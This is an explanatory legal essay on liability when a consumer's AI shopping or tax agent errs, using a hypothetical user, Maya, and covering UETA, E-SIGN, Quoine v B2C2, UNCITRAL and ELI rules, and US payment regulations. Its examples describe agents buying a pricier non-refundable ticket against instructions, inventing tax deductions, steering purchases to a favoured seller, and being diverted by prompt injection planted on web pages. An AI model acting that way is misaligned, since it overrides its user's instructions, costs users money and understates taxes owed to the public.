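# Legal responsibility for transactions completed by a consumer's software agent

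## Who is involved when a software agent acts for a consumer

A software agent is a program that carries out a task for a person, including final steps such as paying or submitting a form, without that person reviewing each step. Most of the agents that companies offered to consumers in 2026 run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent searches websites, compares offers, and fills in and submits forms. When the result is wrong, contract law, payment rules, tax law, statutes on false statements and product liability law help determine who is legally responsible. Legislators and courts developed most of these rules before such programs existed.

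A shopping agent can fill the cart, enter the shipping and payment details and check out. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), which uses order data from the fraud-prevention company's own network, reports 197 times as many agent-placed orders around Black Friday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. The sums are still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payment processor, recorded about $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday; a year earlier, it processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days. Agents often make mistakes. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper.

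Tax is another use. Adobe's survey *The new tax assistant* (2026) found that 26% of US workers were turning to AI for the returns they filed in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. Much of that was probably advice from a chatbot, but agents can now fill in the forms too. *Can AI Do Your Taxes?*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes the site's trial of Perplexity's agent Computer for Taxes. The agent took a wage statement, worked through roughly 20 steps and completed a federal return for the user to file.

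### Maya's ticket and Maya's tax return

Suppose a user, Maya, gives her agent two jobs. She tells it to buy a refundable plane ticket for about $180, and it buys a non-refundable one for $640. She also has it do her federal tax return, for which the developer charges $40. The agent invents deductions, which Maya did not ask it to do, and submits the return. The return shows $14,000 in tax instead of the correct $20,000, an understatement of $6,000.

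Maya is immediately worse off from the ticket. She has paid about $460 more than she meant to, and she may lose the whole $640 if her plans change. The charge will appear on her card statement, and she has good reason to complain, dispute the payment or stop using the agent. The tax return, by contrast, leaves her $6,000 better off unless the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) detects the error. Until then, the public bears the loss, and neither Maya nor the developer has much reason to look for the error. In a PYMNTS trial, the agent's return came out $66 lower than one prepared by a human. A user who cannot tell which figure is right will probably assume the lower one is better work.

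Both kinds of error have happened in practice. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, cite a shopping agent that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* mentions a client who got into trouble with the IRS after an AI tool wrongly advised that cryptocurrency income below $3,000 did not need to be reported. Like Maya's error, this one benefited the taxpayer financially as long as it went unnoticed.

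### The parties

Maya is the user, the consumer for whom the agent acts. The developer is the company that supplies the agent to her. The underlying language model may come from a separate company, the model maker, though some developers build agents on their own models. Several companies can be involved in one tax return. Intuit, which makes the TurboTax software, has a $100 million partnership with OpenAI to put TurboTax inside ChatGPT, and a separate agreement with the AI company Anthropic. When the developer and the model maker are different companies, Maya will usually have a contract with the developer but not the model maker, which affects what she can claim and from whom.

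How the developer earns money also matters. Maya paid $40 for her return, but some agents cost their users nothing. Landymore reports that Meta gives away its Muse agent and hopes to cover the running costs with transaction fees from online checkouts. A developer funded this way earns money when a purchase goes through, even if the user would have been better off without it.

The counterparty is whoever receives the transaction or filing. In this case, the counterparties are the airline, the bank that handles the payment, and the IRS. A counterparty may not know that it is dealing with a program, and it may not have agreed to. Banks have detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The counterparty also does not normally see the user's instruction. The airline receives an order for a $640 non-refundable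 seat with valid card details, and it cannot tell from the order that Maya wanted a refundable seat for about $180.

The last group affected is the public. The IRS receives the false return, but the missing $6,000 is public revenue, and the people who go without it have no part in the transaction and no way of learning about it.

### Who is bound, and who bears the loss

The ticket raises two separate questions. The first is attribution, meaning whose act the purchase legally was, which determines only who has to pay first. If it was Maya's act, she has a contract with the airline and owes the fare. The second is who ultimately bears the loss, once refunds, lawsuits and contract terms are taken into account. Maya may owe the airline $640 and still recover some of it from the airline, through her card issuer or from the developer.

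Someone can also bear a loss from an act that the law does not attribute to them. The tax return is legally Maya's, but the developer may have to pay its own penalty for preparing it badly. If the IRS never finds the invented deductions, the public loses $6,000, although no rule assigned it that loss.

News reports tend to merge the two questions. In November 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported that large US banks were telling customers they could be financially responsible for their agents' mistakes. Such a warning concerns the customer's position against the bank. The bank's view carries no weight on whether the customer can then claim against the developer.

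The law is less settled on who bears the final loss than on attribution. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, found that existing European Union rules give little guidance on how the risk of a wrong purchase should be divided between consumer, agent provider and trader. Busch also wants legislators to clarify whether contracts concluded through agents are valid, so attribution is not fully settled in Europe either.

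Four terms describe how the law assigns a loss or shifts it to someone else. Under strict liability, a person is responsible for a result whether or not they were at fault. Maya, for example, owes the $6,000 in unpaid tax however the error came about. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and a negligent person is liable for the harm that results. Where liability requires knowledge, a person is liable only if they knew the fact that made the act wrongful, such as that a statement on a form was false. An indemnity is a promise or legal duty to cover another person's loss, so that whoever paid first can recover the money. A developer might promise to cover its users' losses, or its terms might require users to cover the developer's.

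A legal requirement of knowledge is hard to apply to software. The program that invented deductions on Maya's tax form has no knowledge in the legal sense, and Maya may not know about the deductions because she left the form to the program.

### Why the program is not an agent in law

The law of agency already answers both questions for human representatives. It governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals). DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* divides the work of agency law into three tasks: defining which relationships count as agency, attributing the consequences of the agent's conduct to the principal, and setting what the principal and agent owe each other.

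If Maya had sent a human assistant to buy the ticket, the assistant could have to bear the loss from the mistake, whether or not the purchase bound her. The assistant's authority would have covered whatever the assistant could reasonably believe Maya wanted, and a non-refundable fare at more than three times the price is well outside that. The airline could still hold Maya to the purchase if her own conduct had given it good reason to think the assistant had authority. She could then claim the overspend from the assistant. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has authority to spend $100, spends $150, and has to pay the $50 difference. By the same reasoning, Maya's assistant would owe her about $460. If the purchase did not bind Maya, the airline could sue the assistant instead, because the law treats someone who acts for another as guaranteeing that they have the authority to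 do so.

None of this applies to a program. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often consult, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another person shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents to do so. A program is not a person in law, as a human being or a company is, and it cannot consent to anything. It owes Maya no enforceable duty of loyalty or obedience. It also owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless even if a court could give one.

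DeMott, who led the drafting of that Restatement, concludes that the law of agency treats such a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter, calculator or fax machine. American e-commerce statutes call these programs "electronic agents" but also treat them as tools. A malfunction therefore has the same consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other tool, even when neither the designer nor the user foresaw it. DeMott contrasts this with the rule for employees, under which an employer can escape liability for harm an employee causes while on a "frolic", lawyers' word for a private excursion outside the job. Maya could not use that argument to avoid responsibility for her agent's $640 purchase.

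The comparison with a fax machine is dated, because DeMott was writing about programs that made transactions within constraints set by their code. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that earlier software agents had a finite set of possible responses, whereas an agent built on a language model has no evident limit to the actions it can generate. But DeMott's conclusion rests on the program's lack of legal personality, and being harder to predict does not make a program a legal person. Unpredictability matters more in deciding who finally bears the loss from the tool's errors, because the less a user can foresee what the tool will do, the weaker the case for making her bear all of it.

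Some legal writers would prefer to treat software agents like human agents. Maya could then argue that the expensive ticket fell outside her agent's authority and did not bind her. But the airline, which neither chose the agent nor saw its instructions, would bear the loss and have no human assistant to sue. Desai and Riedl reject the idea because agency law disciplines people through incentives and penalties, and software does not respond to these as a human agent would. They propose using agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, partly through the interfaces that programs use to send each other requests, which can restrict what an agent can do.

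A software agent that cannot be held liable also owes its user no duties. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but the program would not, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Any duty has to fall on the developer, which is a legal person and could become the user's agent if it agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. Whether a developer has such a duty depends on what it promised its users and what statutes require.

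*AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that courts cannot order software to pay damages. Responsibility must therefore fall on a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other party that the law recognises. A penalty can likewise change an agent's behaviour only through the people who build it, configure it or choose to use it. For the $640 ticket, the possible payers are Maya, the developer, conceivably the model maker, and the airline or the bank that issued her card. The cost of the error in the tax return could fall on Maya and one or both of the companies behind the agent if the IRS finds it, or on the public if the IRS does not.

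## How a purchase by a software agent binds its user

Maya never saw the $640 fare, read its conditions or pressed the button that bought it, but under American law she very probably has a contract with the airline. Around 2000, state and federal legislators ruled out the objection that no human had agreed to a deal between machines. They left most questions about unwanted deals to ordinary contract law, and lawyers disagree about how well that law works for programs whose behaviour the user cannot predict.

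### What the American statutes provide

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without review or action by an individual. A commentary by the law firm Proskauer says today's AI agents arguably qualify. The definition doesn't depend on how the program works internally, so it can cover a language model as well as the stock-ordering software of the 1990s. If the agent stops to show Maya the fare and she approves it, an individual has reviewed the purchase, so it is legally much the same as an order she placed herself.

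Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side can prove this in any way, for instance by showing that a password or other security procedure worked. The official comment treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, to ensure that an order is attributed to the person operating or programming the machine rather than to the machine. Section 9 does not determine the order's legal effect, which depends on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties and other law.

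*Section 14*, the uniform rule as enacted by the Massachusetts General Court, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one, as when a shopper clicks through a checkout page knowing that the click will complete the purchase. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to whatever contract law would otherwise apply.

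Congress passed a parallel federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under its section 101(h), nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain when an action meets that condition. A court in a UETA state can turn to UETA's section 9, but a New York court has less guidance because the state's own statute on electronic signatures does not mention electronic agents. Proskauer expects such a court to look to E-SIGN and perhaps to UETA and its comments. In either place, the statutes stop a user from arguing that no human agreed to the contract, but they do not settle the argument that the user never agreed to that particular purchase.

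### Maya's order under these rules

Maya and the airline both chose to deal online, so UETA applies. Her agent and the airline's booking system, which accepts orders without employee review, both meet section 2's definition of an electronic agent. The order is attributable to Maya under section 9 because the program that sent it was her tool. Under section 14, the two programs could form a contract even though nobody on either side knew of the sale. Contract law then determines the terms, generally by what a party's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person on the other side. The airline received an order for a non-refundable seat at $640, so on that reading Maya agreed to buy one.

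Maya has a somewhat better argument about the ticket's conditions. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes a nearly identical case, in which a user authorises an agent to book travel and the agent picks a non-refundable fare whose terms the user has never reviewed. Courts usually enforce standard online terms because the customer had a chance to read them before clicking. That reasoning is weaker when only the customer's program went through the checkout. The firm therefore expects users of agents to have more success than ordinary online shoppers in arguing that a term is unconscionable, meaning that its content and the way it entered the contract are so unfair that a court will not enforce it. It also expects courts to remain reluctant to strike out standard terms wholesale. Even if the argument worked, it might remove only the ban on refunds and leave her with a ticket at the wrong price.

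### If the agent exceeded its instructions

Maya's most natural defence is that she told the agent to do something else. Proskauer describes similar mistakes, such as a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and whose agent orders a £250 pair from Britain. Another user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. UETA's rules on attribution and formation contain no exception for a program that exceeds its user's limits. The drafters' reason, given in their comment on section 2, is that a tool has no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

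Some writers would look to the law of agency for a limit, even though a program is not an agent in the legal sense. Riedl and Desai illustrate how much discretion a human agent's authority can include with an assistant who must send a document overnight, for no more than $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The assistant may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if there is reason to distrust the mail. Computer scientists face the same difficulty, they note, because nobody can write down every constraint on a task in advance. They suggest that the law on authority may help in assessing who is liable when an AI agent goes too far. According to FBT Gibbons, a court would first ask whether the user had delegated a choice of this merchant, item, price and timing, and then look at the terms of the purchase.

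Under that approach, Maya had not authorised the $640 ticket, but other cases would be harder. Riedl and Desai ask what an agent sent to buy groceries at the best price should do if an outbreak of bird flu has just made eggs expensive. It could pay the high price or come back without a staple food, and a reasonable user might have wanted either.

Borrowing from agency law would also give users only limited help, because that law protects merchants who reasonably rely on an agent's apparent authority, as the airline could have done with a human assistant. Maya gave her program her name, her card details and free access to the airline's checkout, and the airline could not see her $180 budget. A court that adopted this protection for merchants along with the rest of the doctrine might well hold her to the ticket. The result would change if the order had included her limit, for example in a field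 stating that the buyer accepts only refundable fares below $200. The airline could then hardly claim that it relied on her program's authority to buy a $640 non-refundable seat.

### If the merchant knew of a mistake

American contract law sometimes lets a party cancel a contract because of their own mistake. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the deal and have a material effect on it, and either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcement must be unconscionable. A court will not allow cancellation if the mistaken party bore the risk of the mistake, and it can place that risk on someone who went ahead despite knowing that her knowledge was limited. The airline might argue that a user did this when she let a program with a known error rate spend her money unsupervised.

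Maya's main obstacle is that the airline had no reason to suspect anything was wrong, since travellers buy $640 non-refundable seats every day. The dog food buyer has a stronger case, because an order of 101 two-packs for one household would make a shopkeeper ring the customer. But in an online shop, often nobody checks the order. If a program accepts it, someone has to decide whose knowledge counts as the shop's.

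### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with that problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency. Quoine ran a trading platform and placed most of the standing orders that kept its market active. B2C2, an English company, traded there using its own software. Both companies' programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output.

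On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and the list of open orders on the platform dwindled over the next six days. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from that list. Its programmer, a director named Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the list was ever empty. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

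The thin market then distorted the platform's check on customers who had borrowed ether, and the software treated two of them as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because the platform's conditions made completed orders irreversible. Quoine's main defence was that the sales were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake.

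Four of the five judges found for B2C2 on the contract claim. They readily accepted that programs had formed contracts of which both sides were unaware, drawing on a 2007 English decision that insurers were bound by policies their software had issued automatically. Mistake was a harder question, because no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they were made. In Singapore a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if a party merely ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

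The majority looked instead to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, because a deterministic program does what its programmer set it to do. They considered the period from when he wrote the code until the contracts were formed. They asked whether, when he wrote in the fallback price, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake. They included the time after the programming to cover anyone who later learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it.

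Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he chiefly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He could have foreseen these trades only by predicting the whole chain of failures at Quoine. The majority also held that the customers' mistake did not count because it was about whether the platform would work properly, not about a term of the sale.

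Jonathan Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, dissented. Any human trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2's staff realised this when they saw the trades the next morning, and they emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed the trades to be cancelled because both sides recognised a fundamental error as soon as they looked, and it was still easy to put right. *Algorithmic Contracts*, a commentary from the Singapore Law Review, describes his test as allowing a court to set a contract aside if a fundamental error would have been obvious to a reasonable person aware of the circumstances.

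The majority called this kind of exercise artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so the court would not imagine a human reviewing them. That reasoning is persuasive for professional traders who wrote or configured their own software, but less so for a consumer who accepted a developer's product as it came and negotiated nothing with the shop.

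Under the majority's test, Maya would lose, because the people who set up the airline's booking system had no reason to think that only confused programs would buy a $640 seat. She would probably lose under Mance's test too, because her order would not have startled a human ticket clerk. Mance's test would probably free the dog food buyer, but under the majority's test the shop keeps the sale unless somebody there designed the system to profit from absurd orders, or noticed one and let it through. The majority's rule therefore gives a shop little reason to look out for strange orders, although the Singapore Court of Appeal treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge.

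The decision does not bind American or British courts. Mance's solution may be even harder to adopt in English law because, as the majority noted, the English authorities on balance reject a general power to set contracts aside for one party's mistake when the other did not actually know of it. The majority also limited its reasoning about programmers to deterministic software. The airline might instead sell through a language model, and sell Maya a non-refundable fare even though her agent wrote to the model that she needed a refundable one. The airline's records would then contain the information that exposes the mistake, but no programmer would have considered it and no employee would have read it.

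### If someone hijacked the agent

One of the two main ways a stranger can take control of an agent is to steal the user's login and give the agent orders directly. A purchase made this way is not Maya's act under section 9, just as a forged signature would not be hers. The airline could cite the use of the correct password as evidence that the order was hers, but Maya can rebut this by proving the theft. Payment rules have their own tests for unauthorised charges and may protect her separately.

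The other way, which security researchers call prompt injection, is to plant text on a web page that the agent reads and follows as if the user had written it. Here Maya did send the agent out, and it was working for her when the text diverted it. If the seller planted the text, ordinary fraud rules should let her cancel the purchase. If a third party planted it and the seller is innocent, the tool theory points towards holding Maya responsible, because she chose to use a program that strangers could misdirect. She would reply that a purchase dictated by an attacker is no more her act than one made with her stolen password. UETA has no specific rule for this case, and either side could find support in the wording of section 9.

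### The United Nations model law

International drafters have tried to write rules for a software agent's unexpected actions. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law covers programs that behave unpredictably as well as those that follow fixed rules. It has no force until a country enacts it.

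Article 7 attributes an action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent this, and the user need not know what the system is doing at each step. UNCITRAL tells courts in its guide to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the plane ticket, these factors point to Maya, even though the agent's developer controls more of the settings than she does. In a prompt injection attack, they point to different people, since Maya deployed the agent but the attacker steered it and may have benefited.

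Under Article 8, the other party may not rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. Maya might meet the first condition, although the airline would answer that everyone knows shopping agents make mistakes. She would fail the second because, as before, the airline had no sign that the order was wrong. Article 8 would help the dog food buyer more than the majority's test in *Quoine* would, because the shop is judged by what a reasonable person in its place ought to have known.

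Even so, the drafters left judges to resolve the central problem of that case, which was how to establish the state of mind of someone who acts through a program. They considered a rule on this, and one suggestion was to infer the person's state of mind from the program's design and the circumstances in which the person deployed it. Article 8 is optional, so a country can enact the Model Law without it and leave users with the ordinary rules on mistake. Many of those involved thought such a rule unnecessary, and possibly harmful if it interfered with national contract law. The Model Law also gives way to consumer protection law, so a country can treat Maya more generously than it treats a business.

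### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers and academics, designed its rules for consumer contracts from the start. It published them in May 2025 as *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. Christoph Busch, who wrote the CERRE paper on the gaps in European law, was one of the project's four lead authors. The rules are a proposal to legislators and, like the UN text, are not yet binding.

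The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes Article 22, the key provision for Maya, as limiting attribution to the consumer when the assistant's behaviour departs from reasonable expectations, for example through a malfunction or overreach. On that description, the test concerns how the assistant behaved. Article 8 of the UN text also depends on what the other party knew or should have known, and Maya's case failed on that point. Buying a non-refundable ticket at more than three times the intended price is plausibly overreach, so she would have a real chance of escaping the contract under the European rule.

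The airline would then have no buyer for the seat it had sold. At the institute's launch event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this was fair to traders. She also doubted that the rules had really left agency law behind. The institute treats digital assistants as tools, but if their acts bind the user only within limits, they look much like agents with limited authority. The airline may not have to bear the whole loss, because the rules also cover the liability of suppliers, meaning developers, to third parties. Tang thought some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, also warned that parts of the rules could go too far and hold back innovation.

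Article 6 would prevent some of these disputes by requiring suppliers to keep the consumer in control. The assistant would have to ask for confirmation or give the consumer a chance to object, unless the supplier lets the consumer opt out of using the assistant entirely. If Maya had seen the $640 fare for even a minute before the agent paid, she would probably have stopped the purchase. But a consumer who confirms a purchase will find it hard to argue later that it was unexpected.

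Specialists have not settled on what "unexpected" means. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the institute has not adopted, offers businesses three alternative definitions. An outcome could be unexpected because it falls outside the uses set in the parties' contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it deviates from the settings or objectives that the user gave the system. Maya's ticket easily fits the third definition. Under the second, she would have to argue about how reliable such agents generally are.

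The draft also includes a notice requirement that could soften the effect on sellers. Under three of its four options on attribution, a business that does not want to be bound by an unexpected outcome must promptly notify the other side, and one of the three expressly keeps the business bound if it fails to do so. An airline that is notified within an hour can resell the seat. If Maya could wait until the week of the flight, she could reject the ticket simply because her plans had changed. The institute and UNCITRAL plan to extend their work on contract terms to consumer transactions.

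### Who should carry the risk of the unexpected

The case for binding the user begins with her control over the agent and her knowledge of its instructions. Maya chose the agent, gave it her card and could have set a spending limit or asked to approve each purchase. The airline could do none of this and had no access to her instructions. If private instructions could undo a sale, a customer who regretted a purchase could blame the program, and the evidence would be in records that only she and the agent's developer hold. The majority in *Quoine* made a similar point about human buyers, reasoning that contracts would become intolerably uncertain if a party could escape them by asserting a private mistake that the other side could not have known about.

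However, the law's assumptions about the user are out of date. UETA's drafters wrote that the intention needed for a contract comes from the "programming and use of the machine". As Proskauer observes, they seem to have assumed that the programmer and the user want more or less the same thing. But a developer might build an agent that favours a particular shop over a better offer elsewhere. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that its earlier texts assumed the parties, or people working for them, programmed or operated the systems, whereas now a third party often runs the system and the contracting parties have little control over it. A consumer cannot inspect a language model, and its developer may be unable to explain why it chose one fare over another.

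That argument is stronger against making Maya bear the final loss than against holding her to the contract. She could not have predicted this ticket, but she could have predicted that a shopping agent would sometimes overspend, and a merchant dealing with her is entitled to assume that she accepted some of that risk. The developer is usually best able to reduce the risk, because it sees errors across all its users and can change the product. Speakers at the European launch discussed suppliers in this role. If the purchase is attributed to Maya, the developer bears the loss only if she can recover it from the developer afterwards, which depends on the terms of service and on whether $460 is worth pursuing. Article 22 would shift the loss away from her more directly, but the airline would then have the same problem recovering it from the developer.

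## How a mistaken purchase can be undone

If Maya notices the $640 ticket on the day her agent buys it, she can probably cancel it at no charge. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, as long as they book at least a week before departure. The rule covers non-refundable fares, but it applies only to airlines. Also, a user who lets a program shop for her may not check what it bought until the card statement arrives. By then she needs a rule that cancels the contract, or one that requires her bank to return the money even though the contract remains in force.

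### Errors made on someone else's website

Section 10 of UETA, the model statute that lets programs form binding contracts, covers mistakes. The drafters had in mind a person who makes a mistake while using another party's machine. Suppose Maya books a flight herself and types 11 passengers instead of 1, and the airline's site charges her card at once. Under section 10(2), which the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* reproduces, she can cancel if she meets all its conditions.

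The buyer must be an individual, not a company, and the transaction must be automated. She must have made the error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", here the airline's booking system, and that system must have given her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Her claim fails if a page displayed the order for 11 seats and asked her to confirm it.

Once she learns of the error, she must also promptly tell the airline about it and say that she did not intend to be bound by the order. She must take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if the airline tells her to. Finally, she must not have used or benefited from what she received, and the drafters meant this condition strictly. Someone who buys a report by mistake and opens it cannot cancel by deleting the file, because access to the information was already a benefit.

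The parties cannot contract out of this right, so the airline could not remove it by stating in its conditions that all sales are final. A business that wants to avoid such cancellations has to give customers a chance to catch their errors.

### Whether section 10 covers the agent's own mistakes

Several commentators think section 10(2) goes much further. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, warn companies supplying shopping agents that a customer can reverse a mistaken purchase if the agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. One of their examples is a bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *From Chatbot to Checkout*, reads the section similarly and adds that developers cannot avoid it by using their terms to make the user responsible for errors.

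If that view is right, Maya has a strong case for undoing the purchase. Her agent paid without showing her the fare, so she had no chance to stop it. She can give back the seat and recover the $640, provided she has not flown and writes to the airline as soon as she sees the charge.

The wording of section 10(2) does not seem to cover Maya's purchase. She made no error in dealing with the airline's booking system, because her program dealt with it and made the error. The official comment limits section 10(2) to human error. It classes a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, governed by any security procedure the parties had agreed on or, if there was none, by the ordinary law of mistake. That law gives Maya little help, since the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake.

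Her lawyer could argue that section 10(2) applies because the shopping agent is the developer's electronic agent, which would make the developer the "other person". But the section releases her only from the record that this other person received. The developer received her instruction to buy a refundable ticket for about $180, which contained no error, and cancelling that instruction would not cancel the airline's sale.

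Maya has a cleverer argument based on attribution. If the law treats the program's acts as her own, then its mistake is also hers, and she made it while dealing with the airline's system. This contradicts the drafters' comment, and she would also have to show that the system gave no opportunity to correct the error. The airline's site almost certainly displayed the fare and its terms before taking payment, so her program had that opportunity and did not use it. She would have to persuade the court that only an opportunity offered to a human counts.

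Section 10(2) requires a merchant to refund customers when the merchant's own system lacks a safeguard. The commentators' wider reading would, oddly, also require the airline to refund Maya because her developer left out a confirmation step in a product the airline does not control. The narrower reading is therefore more likely, although Stern and Greenwood rightly describe this area as largely untested.

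Section 10(1) may turn out to be more useful to users of agents, because it covers errors by machines as well as people. It applies where two parties have agreed to use a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it. If the other party would have caught the error by following the procedure, the party that followed it can cancel. To illustrate a change made by a machine, the drafters describe a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose computer system turns the order into one for 1,000. Similarly, an airline that agreed to check each order against a spending limit set by the user, and then skipped the check, might have to release the user from the purchase. Maya and her airline had no such agreement. Even if they had, the airline could object that section 10 concerns errors in transmission, whereas Maya's agent chose the wrong ticket and transmitted the order correctly.

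### When a debit payment is unauthorised

If the contract stands, Maya may still get her money back through her bank, but the main federal protection is for unauthorised payments. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and other transfers out of a bank account, and the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the detailed rules, Regulation E for debit and Regulation Z for credit.

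Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a debit transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given her card, code or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. For example, under the CFPB's commentary, a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker use her card is fully liable for what that person spends, even if it exceeds what she permitted.

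The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. Maya might therefore argue that the exclusion cannot apply to her agent. But if no other person initiated the payment, she initiated it herself with a tool, and the payment was never unauthorised. A court might instead regard the developer as the person who initiated it, in which case the exclusion would apply because she gave the developer her card details. The bank can add that she received a benefit, a seat on a plane.

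The result is less certain if Maya never gave the agent a card, but it controlled her web browser and used a card number she had saved there for other purposes. She could argue that she had not given the developer access to that account, although the bank would reply that she had given the program access to the browser.

### When a credit card payment is unauthorised

The test for credit cards is slightly different. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* treats use of a card as unauthorised only if the person using it lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. State law determines whether such authority exists. The CFPB again makes the cardholder liable when someone she allowed to make purchases exceeds her instructions.

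A cardholder's inattention can also create apparent authority. In a federal appeals court decision published by FindLaw, an employee had run up charges on her employer's American Express card. Both sides agreed that she had neither actual nor implied authority, but the court held that the employer had given her apparent authority by repeatedly paying statements that listed her charges. A user who pays for months of her agent's purchases without reading the statements could face the same argument.

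The difference between the two tests matters most when the user gave no permission to buy. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that orders a shirt after its user told it to find one for less than $30 but not to buy it. With a debit card, the exclusion depends on whether the user gave the agent access, whatever she said about using it. With a credit card, the CFPB's comment about exceeded instructions is written for cardholders who granted some authority to make purchases, and this user granted none. The card issuer would have to rely on apparent authority, for instance because the shop received valid credentials from an account the user had connected to the agent.

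### What the caps are worth

Whether a transfer counts as "unauthorised" can greatly affect how much a consumer loses, because federal law limits her liability for unauthorised transfers. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, someone who reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. If she reports it later, the limit rises to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, she is also liable, without a fixed limit, for transfers after those 60 days that the bank proves an earlier report would have prevented.

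A credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized charges, and nothing when a stranger orders online with only the card number and other details printed on the card, because the merchant has no adequate way to identify the cardholder. Maya would therefore owe nothing if a thief had bought the $640 ticket online with her credit card number, but she probably owes the full price because her own agent bought it.

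If a criminal steals Maya's login and uses it to order goods, the caps on her liability should protect her. Her protection is less clear if an attacker hijacks her agent through prompt injection, which fits the credit card rules better than the debit card rules. The CFPB's examples of unauthorised credit card use include a transaction that someone "otherwise initiated" through fraud, even without obtaining the card. The matching debit card comment mentions only a person who obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery. A debit card user would have to rely on the general definition and argue that the attacker, not she or her agent, initiated the transfer.

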